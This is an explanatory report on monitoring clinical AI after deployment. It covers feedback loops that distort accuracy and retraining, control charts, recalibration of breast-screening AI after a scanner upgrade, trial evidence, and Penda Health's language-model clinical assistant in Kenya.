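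A model can stay accurate while its benefit disappears, for instance if alerts stop leading to action, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the model is helping patients. Tracking deaths after launch can reveal that something is wrong, but without a comparison group it can't establish whether the software is responsible.

### How successful treatment lowers measured accuracy

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, and 300 of them would deteriorate without additional treatment. Staff respond to every alert and prevent a third of those cases, so 200 patients deteriorate. The positive predictive value appears to fall from 30% to 20%, although the model and the patients are the same.

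If another 100 patients deteriorate without being flagged, sensitivity also falls, from 75% (300 of 400) to 67% (200 of 300). Calibration seems to worsen too, because the average predicted risk is 30% but the observed rate is now 20%.

A hospital that sees these figures might suspect drift, which could produce the same numbers. Alerts can also do harm while the figures improve. The table includes a case in which staff take a high score to mean that a patient is beyond help and limit the patient's care.

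| Response to 1,000 alerts | Patients who deteriorate | Apparent positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Staff change nothing | 300 | 30% |
| Staff treat, preventing 100 cases | 200 | 20% |
| Staff limit care, causing 100 more | 400 | 40% |

A model can look most accurate when its alerts do the most harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrated this with a hypothetical cancer centre, where withholding radiotherapy made a model's predictions of poor outcomes come true. By their argument, a hospital can't approve a model just because it stayed accurate after launch. It also has to know what staff did with the predictions.

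### What happens when the hospital retrains

The danger grows if the hospital tries to fix the apparent fall in accuracy. Suppose the 1,000 flagged patients all have fast breathing and falling blood pressure, and the software raises an alert when predicted risk passes 25%. Each year another 1,000 patients arrive with the same signs, and the hospital retrains the model on the previous year's records.

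| Year | Predicted risk | Alert | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 300 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 200 |

In the year 1 records, only 20% of patients with this pattern deteriorated, because staff treated them. The retrained model therefore rates the pattern as low risk and stops flagging it. In year 2 these patients get no extra treatment, and 100 more of them deteriorate than in year 1. The alerts return after the next retraining.

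The pattern would be less regular in real hospitals, since doctors notice some of these patients without an alert. Keeping older records in the training data also makes the swing smaller, but the estimate still ends up below 30%. Recalibration, the mildest remedy for drift, can cause the same harm as retraining. Lowering the intercept by 0.54 reduces a predicted risk of 30% to 20% and stops the same alerts. Using the higher of the old and new scores, as proposed for SPARRA, would keep the patients flagged.

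In the preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this loop with real records. In one experiment, they divided intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019 into ten equal periods. They trained a model on one period to predict death and applied it to the next. To imitate successful treatment, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for some of the patients the model had correctly flagged. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

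In the mildest version, using the model prevented 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted. After one retraining, the AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 without this effect. Specificity, the share of survivors the model leaves unflagged, was 27% instead of 44%, which means 730 false alarms per 1,000 survivors instead of 560.

Those figures probably exaggerate the usual effect. Specificity varied widely between periods even without intervention, and averaged over all the retrainings, it fell from 60% to 48%. The researchers also assumed that 1% of patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk died through neglect, so successful treatment may not explain the whole decline. But the retrained models did tend to underestimate risk, as in the worked example.

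The effect can also spread to other models. Kidney injury often precedes death in intensive care, so a tool that prevents kidney injury also changes the records from which a later model learns to predict death. Vaid and colleagues simulated this with records from New York's Mount Sinai hospitals, in which 404 of 1,074 deaths in the training data were linked to kidney injury. When the kidney tool prevented half the cases it correctly predicted, the simulation changed 185 of those deaths to survivals. A mortality model trained on the changed records had a specificity of 54%, compared with 63% without the kidney tool.

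The researchers tried two fixes. Adding an input that showed whether staff had already acted on a prediction for a patient made the model rely too heavily on that input. Removing those patients from the training data left fewer examples of serious illness. Neither fix fully restored performance, and both depend on the hospital recording which alerts staff acted on. Without those records, the hospital would have to discard the data from every flagged patient.

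Retraining slightly improved the bed-prediction model in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, but the simulation used past records, so the model's predictions could not affect anyone's care.

### When false alarms come true

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated the opposite feedback loop in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*. A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctor believes it and offers palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The records then contain a death that appears to confirm the prediction, and the next version of the model learns from it.

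Researchers used 31,269 intensive-care stays, of which about 10% ended in death. Each time the model wrongly predicted a death, they changed the patient's recorded outcome to death, as if doctors always believed the model's predictions. They set the threshold so that the first model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, and reset it after every update to aim for the same rate.

With each update, the model wrongly flagged more survivors in a separate set of unaltered records. The AUC barely changed because the updates had raised many patients' scores without much changing their ranking. Resetting the threshold didn't help because the new threshold was based partly on the altered records, in which some false alarms counted as correct.

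Adam and colleagues acknowledge that full trust in the model is a worst case. The rate of false alarms rose more slowly when the simulated doctors accepted only some of the predictions. Training on the latest data alone, which is often the best way to adapt to drift, was among the worst ways to update the model. Removing every flagged patient from the new training data worked best. Vaid and colleagues got a less encouraging result from a similar repair, but the two studies simulated different feedback loops, so the better result doesn't show that the repair would work for an alert that prevents deaths.

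### Monitoring the untreated patients

A hospital can try to avoid the distortion by judging the model only on flagged patients who did not get extra treatment, since treatment has not altered their outcomes. Suppose staff in the worked example treat 800 of the 1,000 flagged patients and leave 200 untreated. If those 200 are typical, 60 of them deteriorate, and the hospital measures the original rate of 30%. The rate among all 1,000 flagged patients would be 22%.

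Staff mostly treat patients with high scores, so the untreated group is healthier than the rest of the ward, and the model's AUC in that group is a poor guide to its overall performance. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding medical interventions* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests whether untreated patients with a given predicted risk still deteriorate at the same rate as before. If doctors also base their decisions on something outside the model, such as a patient's frailty, the comparison has to hold that constant too.

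Their tool is a type of control chart called a CUSUM (cumulative sum). For each untreated patient i, let Yᵢ be 1 if the patient deteriorates and 0 if not, and let pᵢ be the risk expected from the model's earlier performance. The difference Yᵢ − pᵢ is positive when a patient does worse than expected. In its simplest form, the chart plots

C(t) = the largest value, over every starting patient s up to t, of |(Yₛ − pₛ) + … + (Yₜ − pₜ)|

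The chart adds up the differences from each possible starting point to the latest patient and keeps the largest total, ignoring its sign. It tries every starting point because nobody knows in advance when performance changed. Here are four untreated patients, each with an expected risk of 20%:

| Patient | Deteriorated | Y − p | C(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | No | −0.2 | 0.4 |
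| 3 | Yes | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Yes | +0.8 | 1.6 |

After the fourth patient, the largest total comes from starting at patient 3 (0.8 + 0.8), so the two early good outcomes don't cancel out the later bad ones. The full version also multiplies each difference by the patient's predicted risk and other chosen features, which helps it detect a change confined to high-risk patients.

The chart sounds an alarm when C(t) passes a control limit, which the software recalculates as patients arrive. The software simulates outcomes many times for the patients seen so far, assuming nothing has changed, and sets the limit so that only a chosen share of the simulated charts would cross it. Because the limit is based on the patients on the chart, treating more high-risk patients should not trigger an alarm by itself.

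The method needs one of two assumptions about how doctors choose whom to treat. The simpler one is that treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk and recorded features would have fared equally well without treatment. This assumption fails if a nurse notices that one of two patients with the same score looks grey and calls a doctor only for him.

The alternative allows for such judgement as long as its effect stays constant. Suppose 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% would deteriorate if none were treated. Staff treat the sickest, so only 20% of those left untreated deteriorate. If the underlying risk rises to 40% and staff choose patients in the same way, the untreated rate rises to 30%. The chart then shows the correct 10-point increase, even though both of its rates are below the underlying risk.

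If staff sense that the model has got worse, they may rely more on their own judgement and pick out the sickest patients more successfully, which would hide the decline. When Feng and colleagues simulated such a change at the exact moment the model deteriorated, the chart's power to detect the problem dropped by 30%. They consider that timing unlikely because doctors would have to know immediately that performance had changed.

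Heavy reliance on the alerts can also delay the discovery of errors in the model. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost no one below it. When the model went wrong mainly for high-risk patients, the chart took much longer to show the error, because few of those patients remained untreated. A hospital that responds to every alert therefore has the least information about the patients who are flagged.

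### The nausea model

Feng and colleagues tested the chart on records of surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. The model predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. Patients counted as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. The researchers trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019, used 200 later patients to set up the chart, and began monitoring in mid-December 2019.

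The chart triggered an alarm in late 2020, after its line had been climbing since about May. The pandemic had changed which patients were having surgery, and infection had affected many patients' general health. The anaesthesia department had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The chart could not be used to separate the effects of these changes, so a hospital would still have had to investigate before choosing a remedy.

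The test is only modest evidence for the method. The researchers had accepted a 20% chance that a chart would raise an alarm when nothing was wrong. They also had to assume that treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk were comparable. The department's new drug practice makes that comparison somewhat less reliable, because the untreated group included anyone who had received a single drug. If more patients in that group began to get one drug instead of none, their risk would change even though they still counted as untreated.

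The researchers also ran a version that retrained the model after every ten patients. They used 40% of the incoming records for retraining and 60% for monitoring, because using the same outcomes for both would undermine the statistics. The AUC, which had fallen to 0.59 early in the pandemic, recovered to 0.63, and the chart showed no change in calibration. But splitting the records slowed the setup, so monitoring of this version began only in October 2020, months after the problems started. The test therefore doesn't show that retraining would have kept the model well calibrated through the first wave.

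The method does not yet handle some other complications that hospitals would face. It assumes that outcomes are known immediately and that treatment is a clear yes or no, but staff on a ward may respond to an alert with anything from a second look to a transfer to intensive care.

### Withholding some alerts at random

A hospital can avoid assumptions about how doctors choose by hiding a random share of the alerts. The software still calculates and stores every score. Suppose it withholds 100 of the 1,000 alerts. About 30 of those 100 patients deteriorate, compared with 180 (20%) of the 900 whose alerts staff see. The model is therefore still right about 30% of the time, and the 10-point gap between the groups measures the benefit of the alerts. The hospital can also use the withheld group's outcomes for retraining, because no alert has influenced them.

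With only 100 patients in the withheld group, the standard error of the 10-point gap is nearly 5 points, so the hospital would need to continue longer or withhold more alerts to be confident of the benefit.

The ethical objection is that withholding a useful warning harms people. In this example, about 10 fewer of the 100 patients would have deteriorated if staff had seen their alerts. Adam and colleagues are also concerned that doctors would not accept the random variation in practice, because similar patients would appear to get inconsistent predictions. Staff may also come to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, which could leave a patient with a hidden alert worse off than before the hospital had the software.

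The objection to withholding alerts from some patients assumes that the alerts help. When the only evidence is a before-and-after comparison, a doctor can honestly doubt that they do. Some alerts also lead to antibiotics for people without an infection, a harm that Boussina and colleagues did not measure. Patients whose alerts are withheld still receive the care that everyone received before the software arrived, provided the hospital tells staff that some alerts are missing. Doctors have accepted such trials before. Boussina and colleagues cite a 142-patient randomised trial of a sepsis algorithm, which found fewer deaths and shorter stays, and a small randomised project at one hospital using Epic's sepsis score.

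Going without a comparison group can also harm patients. In the retraining example, 100 more people deteriorated in the year after the hospital misread its data, ten times the harm from withholding 100 alerts. A hospital could avoid that mistake by never retraining its model, but then it could not correct real drift.

This reply weakens as evidence grows that the alerts help. If trials had shown that a hospital's alerts prevent 4 deaths among every 100 high-risk patients, hiding them from 1,000 such patients would lead to about 40 more deaths. Few doctors would agree to that to get cleaner data. Random withholding is easier to justify early on, with a set end date, or when it is limited to patients just above the alert threshold, who probably gain least from an alert. That limit, however, leaves the hospital with little information about its highest-risk patients.

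## Breast-screening AI: a scanner upgrade and a two-year wait for results

The Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 guidance includes a case study of a breast-screening AI tool that began flagging nearly half of all mammograms (breast X-rays) after a routine upgrade of the mammography software. Its recall rate, the share of women it would call back for more tests, had tripled, although the AI software had not changed. Clinics can easily detect a sudden jump like this because they can count recalls every day, but finding out whether a tool misses cancers takes two years or more. In the meantime, screening services rely on quicker measurements, all of which can mislead.

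### The scanner upgrade

Researchers in Aberdeen tested a commercial tool called Mia on mammograms from 55,916 women who attended NHS screening in north-east Scotland between 2016 and 2019. They ran it on old images and it affected nobody's care, although the Royal College's guidance presents the tool as already in use at the site. The guidance also merges two separate findings.

One was that the vendor's threshold did not suit the scanners. Mia scores each woman's images from 0 to 1, and the vendor's preset threshold for a recall was 0.11. At that setting the tool would have recalled 48% of the women over the whole period, before and after the upgrade, compared with the 5% the screening service had recalled. Nobody had previously evaluated Mia on this scanner model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions.

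The vendor then chose a new threshold of 0.29, using a sample of local images that included 200 confirmed cancers, and the effect of the upgrade became visible. On each of four scanners, the AI's monthly recall rate jumped from between 8% and 13% to between 24% and 39%. The jumps came on different dates, and the image files showed that each matched an upgrade of that scanner's software. The staggered dates made the cause easier to find, as they do in a trial with a stepped rollout, because a change in the women attending would probably have affected all four scanners at once. The new images did not have the same effect on the radiologists and other staff who read the mammograms. The first reader's monthly recall rate stayed between 2.5% and 7.9% throughout.

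The remedy was a separate threshold for each version of the scanner software, 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it. The researchers tested both thresholds on 45,444 mammograms that the vendor had not used for calibration.

| | Preset threshold | Threshold for each software version | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Cancers flagged, of 303 found at screening | 298 | 277 | 261 |

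The new thresholds avoided 16,033 recalls but missed 21 more cancers, or about 760 recalls avoided for each additional cancer missed. The Royal College says that the recalibrated rate "aligned with clinical expectations", which is a generous description because the rate was still more than twice the first reader's. British screening services are expected to recall fewer than 9% of women after two readers have seen the images and a third has settled any disagreement. Human readers would therefore have had to dismiss many of Mia's false alarms.

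Recalibration also took time and data. Too few of the women screened after the upgrade had cancer, so the vendor needed another 35 known cancers from one of the upgraded scanners. At Aberdeen's rate of about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, a clinic has to screen about 4,300 women to find 35. Until then, it can raise the threshold to lower the recall rate, but it can't measure well how many more cancers the AI will miss as a result.

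Other tools are also sensitive to the scanner. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's tool on mammograms from five NHS screening services. The tool recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a Selenia Dimensions, the same model as Aberdeen's, and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. In Switzerland, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial tool's performance on three devices, using both a general threshold and one for each device. The 22,673 mammograms included only 130 cancers, an average of 43 per device, which is a small number for setting a threshold.

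### A control chart for the recall rate

A weekly control chart would have caught the jump in the Royal College's version of the case. Suppose a clinic reads 500 mammograms a week and its tool normally flags 16% of them, the baseline implied by a tripling to nearly 50%. The usual upper limit is three standard errors above the baseline:

upper limit = 0.16 + 3 × √(0.16 × 0.84 / 500) ≈ 0.21

The clinic would investigate any week in which the tool flagged 105 or more mammograms. The tool would flag about 240 in the first week after the upgrade. The clinic would also investigate a fall below the lower limit of 11%, since a sudden drop in recalls could mean that the tool has stopped detecting cancers.

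The chart is much worse at detecting slow drift. If the recall rate rises to 18%, the tool flags 90 mammograms in an average week, well below the limit. The chance of an alarm is about 4.5% each week, so the clinic would wait 22 weeks on average, during which the tool would flag about 220 more women than usual. Plotting four-week totals lowers the limit to 18.5% and shortens the average wait to about 14 weeks, but a sudden jump could then go unnoticed for most of a month. A clinic can run both charts, or also use a CUSUM chart, which adds up small weekly differences from the usual rate.

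Recall rates in a real clinic also vary more than this formula predicts. Kelly and colleagues found large swings from week to week, partly because the mix of women changes. Women attending for the first time have no earlier images for comparison, and the first reader recalled 11.8% of them, compared with 5.5% of all women. Limits that allow only for chance would therefore trigger too many false alarms. Limits based on the clinic's own past weeks are more realistic, but they are wider, so a small drift is even harder to see.

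### Why the outcome takes years

The most important outcome is the interval cancer. *The Lancet*'s report on the Swedish MASAI trial, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), defines this as a breast cancer that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. Women in the UK attend screening every three years, so a full count takes longer there.

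Services learn about cancers found at screening much sooner, usually once a biopsy confirms them. But human readers already noticed these cancers, so a test of AI that uses only them is too easy. Kelly and colleagues followed 115,973 women for 39 months after a screen and checked which of their cancers Google's tool would have flagged in the original images.

| When the cancer was found | Cancers | Flagged by the tool |
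|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 876 | 91% |
| Between screens | 336 | 25% |
| At the next screen, about three years later | 789 | 25% |
| Total | 2,001 | 54% |

A service that measured sensitivity after three months would report 91%, and three years later it would have to revise that to 54%. The first human reader's sensitivity on the same basis was 44%, so the lower figure doesn't mean the tool is poor. Some of the later cancers were invisible at the original screen or had not yet developed.

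Interval cancers are also rare. A clinic that screens 500 women a week sees about 26,000 a year. At the rate in MASAI's control group, 1.76 per 1,000, about 46 of them would have an interval cancer. A three-sigma control limit would be 66, so even a 25% rise, to 57, would probably not trigger an alarm. The clinic would not have a full count until two years after the last of those women was screened, and its scanner software may have changed by then.

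### What the large studies found

The MASAI trial enrolled more than 100,000 women to avoid the problem of small numbers and assigned them to groups at random to deal with confounding. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*, software in the other group scored each mammogram, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the risk, and marked suspicious areas.

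The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning that its interval-cancer rate was not worse than the rate without AI by more than a margin set in advance. AI-supported screening met this standard. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, among 105,934 women divided equally between the groups.

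ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the difference as a 12% reduction. That claims too much. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and a gap of 11 could easily be chance. A rough 95% confidence interval based on those counts runs from about a third fewer interval cancers with AI to nearly a fifth more. The trial is good evidence that the new method was not much worse, which matters because it also saved a lot of work. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, while the number of cancers found at screening rose by 29% without additional false positives.

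The significance of the additional cancers is less clear. epocrates gives the sensitivity of standard screening in the trial as 73.8%. Together with the interval-cancer rates, this implies that standard screening found about 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women and AI-supported screening about 6.4. The AI group therefore had about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 detected at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the rest may be cancers that the next screening round would have found, in women who could benefit from earlier treatment, and others may be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many there are of each kind, but ecancer reports fewer aggressive and advanced cancers in the AI group during that time, which suggests that at least some of the earlier detection was useful.

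The German PRAIM study covers more women but provides weaker evidence about the effect of AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023, 260,739 of them with AI support. Every mammogram had two readers.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
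| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Biopsies that found cancer | 64.5% | 59.2% |

The radiologists chose when to use AI, so the comparison may be confounded. If they tended to switch it on for mammograms that looked suspicious, the AI group would contain more cancers regardless of whether the software helped. Cancer detection and recall rates, which are available soon after screening, indicate that radiologists using AI found more cancers without recalling more women. They do not measure how many cancers the radiologists missed.

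### What a clinic can measure in the meantime

Kelly and colleagues had no outcome data to work with when they ran Google's tool silently at 12 London screening sites from November 2023 to February 2024. They had set its thresholds using mammograms from around 2016. After about two weeks, the tool was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers wanted the tool's recall rate to stay within 2 percentage points of the first reader's, so they raised the thresholds. The tool's rate then dropped to 6.7% at the first service, exactly 2 points above the reader's, but only to 10% at the second, still 5 points above.

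Using the recall rate in this way assumes that the additional recalls are false alarms. If cancer becomes more common among the women attending, the recall rate should rise, and a clinic that raises the threshold to bring it back down will miss some of those cancers. In London, cancer was more common after the threshold change than before it. Screening found only 73 cancers in the whole run, and Kelly and colleagues estimate that reliably checking a single subgroup, such as one ethnic group, would need 150 to 200.

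The recall rate can also stay steady while a tool misses more cancers. Suppose a tool flags 1,600 of 10,000 women, including 73 of the 80 who have cancer. After an upgrade it still flags 1,600, but it misses 20 of the women with cancer it would have flagged before and flags 20 women with harmless shadows instead. The recall rate is still 16%, but missed cancers have risen from 7 to 27.

Comparing the tool with the readers can reveal some of these swaps because the readers may recall women whom the tool has cleared. The Royal College lists temporarily suspending the tool as one possible response to rising disagreement. But disagreement can also rise because the readers change. Between 2016 and 2023, the London readers came to recall fewer women who did not have cancer, which would increase their disagreement with an unchanged tool.

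Disagreement can also fall because readers start to accept the AI's output without checking it. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, looked for this among eight readers at two NHS trusts, who accepted or rejected AI findings on chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months. At one trust, where experienced radiographers had time set aside for the task, agreement did not rise. At the other, where trainee radiologists fitted it around their clinical duties, agreement rose from about 70% to about 83% in the researchers' statistical model, though no individual trainee's record crossed its control limits. The trainees may have become careless, or they may have learned when the tool was reliable. The study could not distinguish these explanations because it had no confirmed diagnoses. A clinic would get a clearer comparison if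 readers recorded their own opinion before seeing the AI's.

#### Agreement among several models

Other models can replace the human reader in this comparison. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model (EMM), which checks a commercial tool that detects bleeding in the brain. Five models with different designs, all trained for the same task, examine each scan. The radiologist can have more confidence in the tool's result if all five agree with it, and should look again if only one or two do. The method needs only the tool's output, so it works even when the vendor keeps the tool's internal workings secret.

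The team tested EMM on nearly 3,000 head scans. When the tool reported a bleed, warnings about low agreement improved overall accuracy regardless of how common bleeds were. When the tool reported no bleed, the warnings helped only if bleeds were fairly common, because false alarms often outweighed the benefit when bleeds were rare. Using four or five models worked best. Performance also differed by sex, age and race, probably because some groups were under-represented in the training data. The brief gives no accuracy figures, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

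The result for negative scans is discouraging for breast screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer. With Aberdeen's recalibrated thresholds, Mia would clear about 8,700 of 10,000 women, including 7 with cancer. If an ensemble flagged 5% of those results, radiologists would have to recheck 435 mammograms to find at most 7 cancers. The agreement score will also stay high if all six models make the same mistake, which may happen if new scanner software makes harmless tissue look suspicious.

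#### Separate tests for the data and the performance

A clinic can detect a change in its images long before it can tell whether the change has affected performance. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose two stages of testing. The first checks whether the data have changed. Comparing old and new images requires no labels, but testing for concept drift does, because it also depends on the diagnoses. If the data have changed, the second stage uses labels to test whether performance has fallen by more than clinicians will tolerate.

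One of the tests they list for the first stage is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. A clinic could apply it to the tool's scores, which serve as a rough summary of the images. For every possible score x, let F₀(x) be the share of old scores at or below x, and F₁(x) the share of new ones. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|

In the control-chart example, the share of scores below the recall threshold fell from 84% before the upgrade to about 52% after it, so D is at least 0.32. With 500 mammograms from each period, a gap above about 0.09 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the test detects the upgrade at once. It would not detect a drift in the recall rate from 16% to 18% if the largest gap anywhere in the scores were 0.02.

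With 50,000 mammograms from each period, the limit drops to about 0.009 and the test detects the drift. But with that much data it also detects changes too small to affect anyone, so a clinic shouldn't recalibrate based on this test alone. The test can also miss concept drift because it uses no labels. If pathologists changed which early growths they counted as cancer, the tool's accuracy would change but the images and scores would look the same.

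The tests that need labels are delayed by the wait for interval cancers, like any other check on accuracy. To make better use of scarce labels, Dolin and colleagues suggest that experts examine the cases where models are least certain, such as those where the models in an ensemble disagree. They cite work showing that a statistical test can remain valid when a clinic chooses its cases this way. However, their paper is a position paper and does not test the full procedure in a hospital.

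### Pooling data across hospitals

Pooling data from several clinics makes it easier to detect changes in rare outcomes. The clinic in the earlier example would need a rise of about 44% in interval cancers to cross its control limit. Ten such clinics together would expect 458 interval cancers a year, and a rise of 14% would cross the limit. They would still have to wait two years for the count. Each clinic would also need its own chart, because if the recall rate rose from 16% to 18% at only one clinic, the combined rate would rise only to 16.2%.

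Luis and colleagues tested FAMOS, a federated system in which each hospital analyses its own images and shares only summary results. This gives a central team an overview without moving patients' records. The researchers simulated its use by running two commercial chest X-ray tools on 898 past X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other. The system monitored the images and the tools' findings as well as the readers' agreement.

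It marked 78 of the 898 images at the first trust as unusual, and most of those had real problems, such as a badly positioned patient. The researchers had set the limit to mark roughly the most unusual tenth, so the number of marked images means little. To monitor the tools' findings, they used a CUSUM adjusted for patients' age and sex, designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that a tool would report a given abnormality. Most findings were stable, but four triggered signals, including a rise in one tool's reports of masses in the centre of the chest. Some of these signals may be false alarms, because there were many charts and each had a 5% chance of producing one.

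The simulation shows that hospitals can run such a system, but it is weak evidence that the system would catch a fault. The researchers did not introduce a known fault, such as a scanner upgrade, to see whether the charts would show it. Some of them work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

The researchers accidentally lost the second trust's raw monitoring data because the platform deleted it after 30 days, before they had extracted it. They could therefore report on images and findings at only one site. A breast-screening service that kept its AI scores for only 30 days could never match them to interval cancers. Services need to keep each score, along with the AI and scanner software versions, for at least two years, or more than three in the UK.

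### When no radiologist reads the image

*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers a proposal to let software issue the report whenever it judges a chest X-ray normal. There would then be no human reading of those X-rays to compare with the AI's. British rules currently require a human to sign off each report, but one product already has European approval for this use. The paper cites studies in which such tools caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but unnecessarily sent between 33% and 72% of the normal ones to a radiologist.

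Hospitals would lose the discrepancy audits they normally use to find reporting errors, and they might discover a missed tumour only when the patient returned with symptoms. Staff could report such cases as incidents, but according to the paper, they rarely report problems with medical devices.

The random re-reading that the paper proposes would restore some of the missing labels. Suppose that in three months the software clears 12,000 X-rays and passes the rest to radiologists, who find 2,400 that are abnormal. Radiologists also re-read 600 of the cleared X-rays, or 1 in 20, and find 3 abnormal ones. Each of these stands for 20, so the software probably missed about 60:

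estimated sensitivity = 2,400 / (2,400 + 60) ≈ 97.6%

With only 3 errors in the sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 93% to 99.5%. Re-reading more images narrows the interval, but showing that errors are very rare takes many re-readings. If radiologists find no errors in 300 cleared X-rays, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 re-readings without an error.

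The sample has to be random. If radiologists re-read only the X-rays that a doctor has questioned, they will find more errors per image but won't be able to estimate the overall error rate. They should also not know which images the software has cleared, since that could influence their reading. Mixing the sample into their ordinary work is the simplest way to do this. The paper separately suggests giving radiologists some normal X-rays to keep them confident at recognising them, and having trainees re-report cleared images as practice. The same sample could serve both of these purposes as well as measuring errors.

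Breast screening faces a milder version of the problem when AI sends low-risk mammograms to one radiologist instead of two, as in MASAI. A service could have a second radiologist read a random sample of these mammograms, but that would catch only cancers a radiologist can see. In Aberdeen, readers reviewed the earlier mammograms of 86 women with interval cancers and found no visible sign of the cancer in 68 cases, even in hindsight, so a second reading would have recorded those mammograms as correctly cleared.

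## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: redesigned from use, then tested in a trial

AI Consult checks a clinician's notes during a patient's visit and warns of possible mistakes. It runs on a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, and Penda Health uses it at its primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda redesigned the tool after watching how staff used it. Doctors who later read the notes found fewer errors when the clinician had the tool, but a randomised trial found no significant difference in how patients fared. AI Consult comments on everything from coughs to chest pain, so Penda has no single result to check it against, whereas breast-screening services can eventually compare an AI reading with a cancer diagnosis.

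### A second opinion on request

Penda is a social enterprise whose 16 clinics are open day and night and handle about 400,000 visits a year. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to call on.

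Before AI Consult, Penda tried simpler software. In 2019 and 2020 it used fixed decision trees to add reminders for some common conditions to its patient records. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from 40%, the national baseline, to more than 90% within a year, though Penda was making other improvements at the same time. The decision trees could not cover the variety of complaints that clinical officers see, whereas a language model can comment on almost any of them.

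Version 1 of AI Consult went live in February 2024. To get a second opinion, a clinical officer clicked a button in the patient's record and chose a type of feedback. The software then sent the notes, without the patient's name, to a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o by July 2024). Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases, scoring each response from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and found no harmful advice. The remaining case had too few notes to assess.

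*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, less reassuring review, in which a panel of physicians examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. They judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained harmful recommendations, most often an unsuitable medicine, and that 37 of these raised major concerns. Clinicians had adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 cases, although follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients. Some mistakes came from shorthand. For example, the model interpreted "FGC", which clinicians use for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

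Luck could explain part of the gap between the two reviews. If 2.5% of responses raise major concerns, a sample of 99 has about an 8% chance of containing none. But if 7.8% were harmful by the audit's standard, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The panel probably applied a stricter standard than Penda's own staff. The panel also reviewed only the longest type of response, which contained more advice to object to.

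Penda acted on low use of version 1. Clinicians consulted it in only about 60% of visits, according to Korom and colleagues. Agweyu and colleagues put the figure at 47% for July to September 2024, with use rising over the period. Even when clinicians asked for advice, they often ignored it, leaving their notes unchanged in 62% of the visits the panel reviewed. Version 1 also gave advice only on request, so it couldn't help a clinician who didn't suspect a mistake.

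### Automatic checks and three colours

Version 2, which Penda introduced in January 2025, doesn't wait to be asked. When a clinical officer finishes typing in one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o. It adds standing instructions, called a prompt, which summarise Kenyan guidelines and Penda's procedures and give examples of mild and serious problems. The model returns a reason, a suggested action and one of three colours:

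- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

After acknowledging a red alert, the officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

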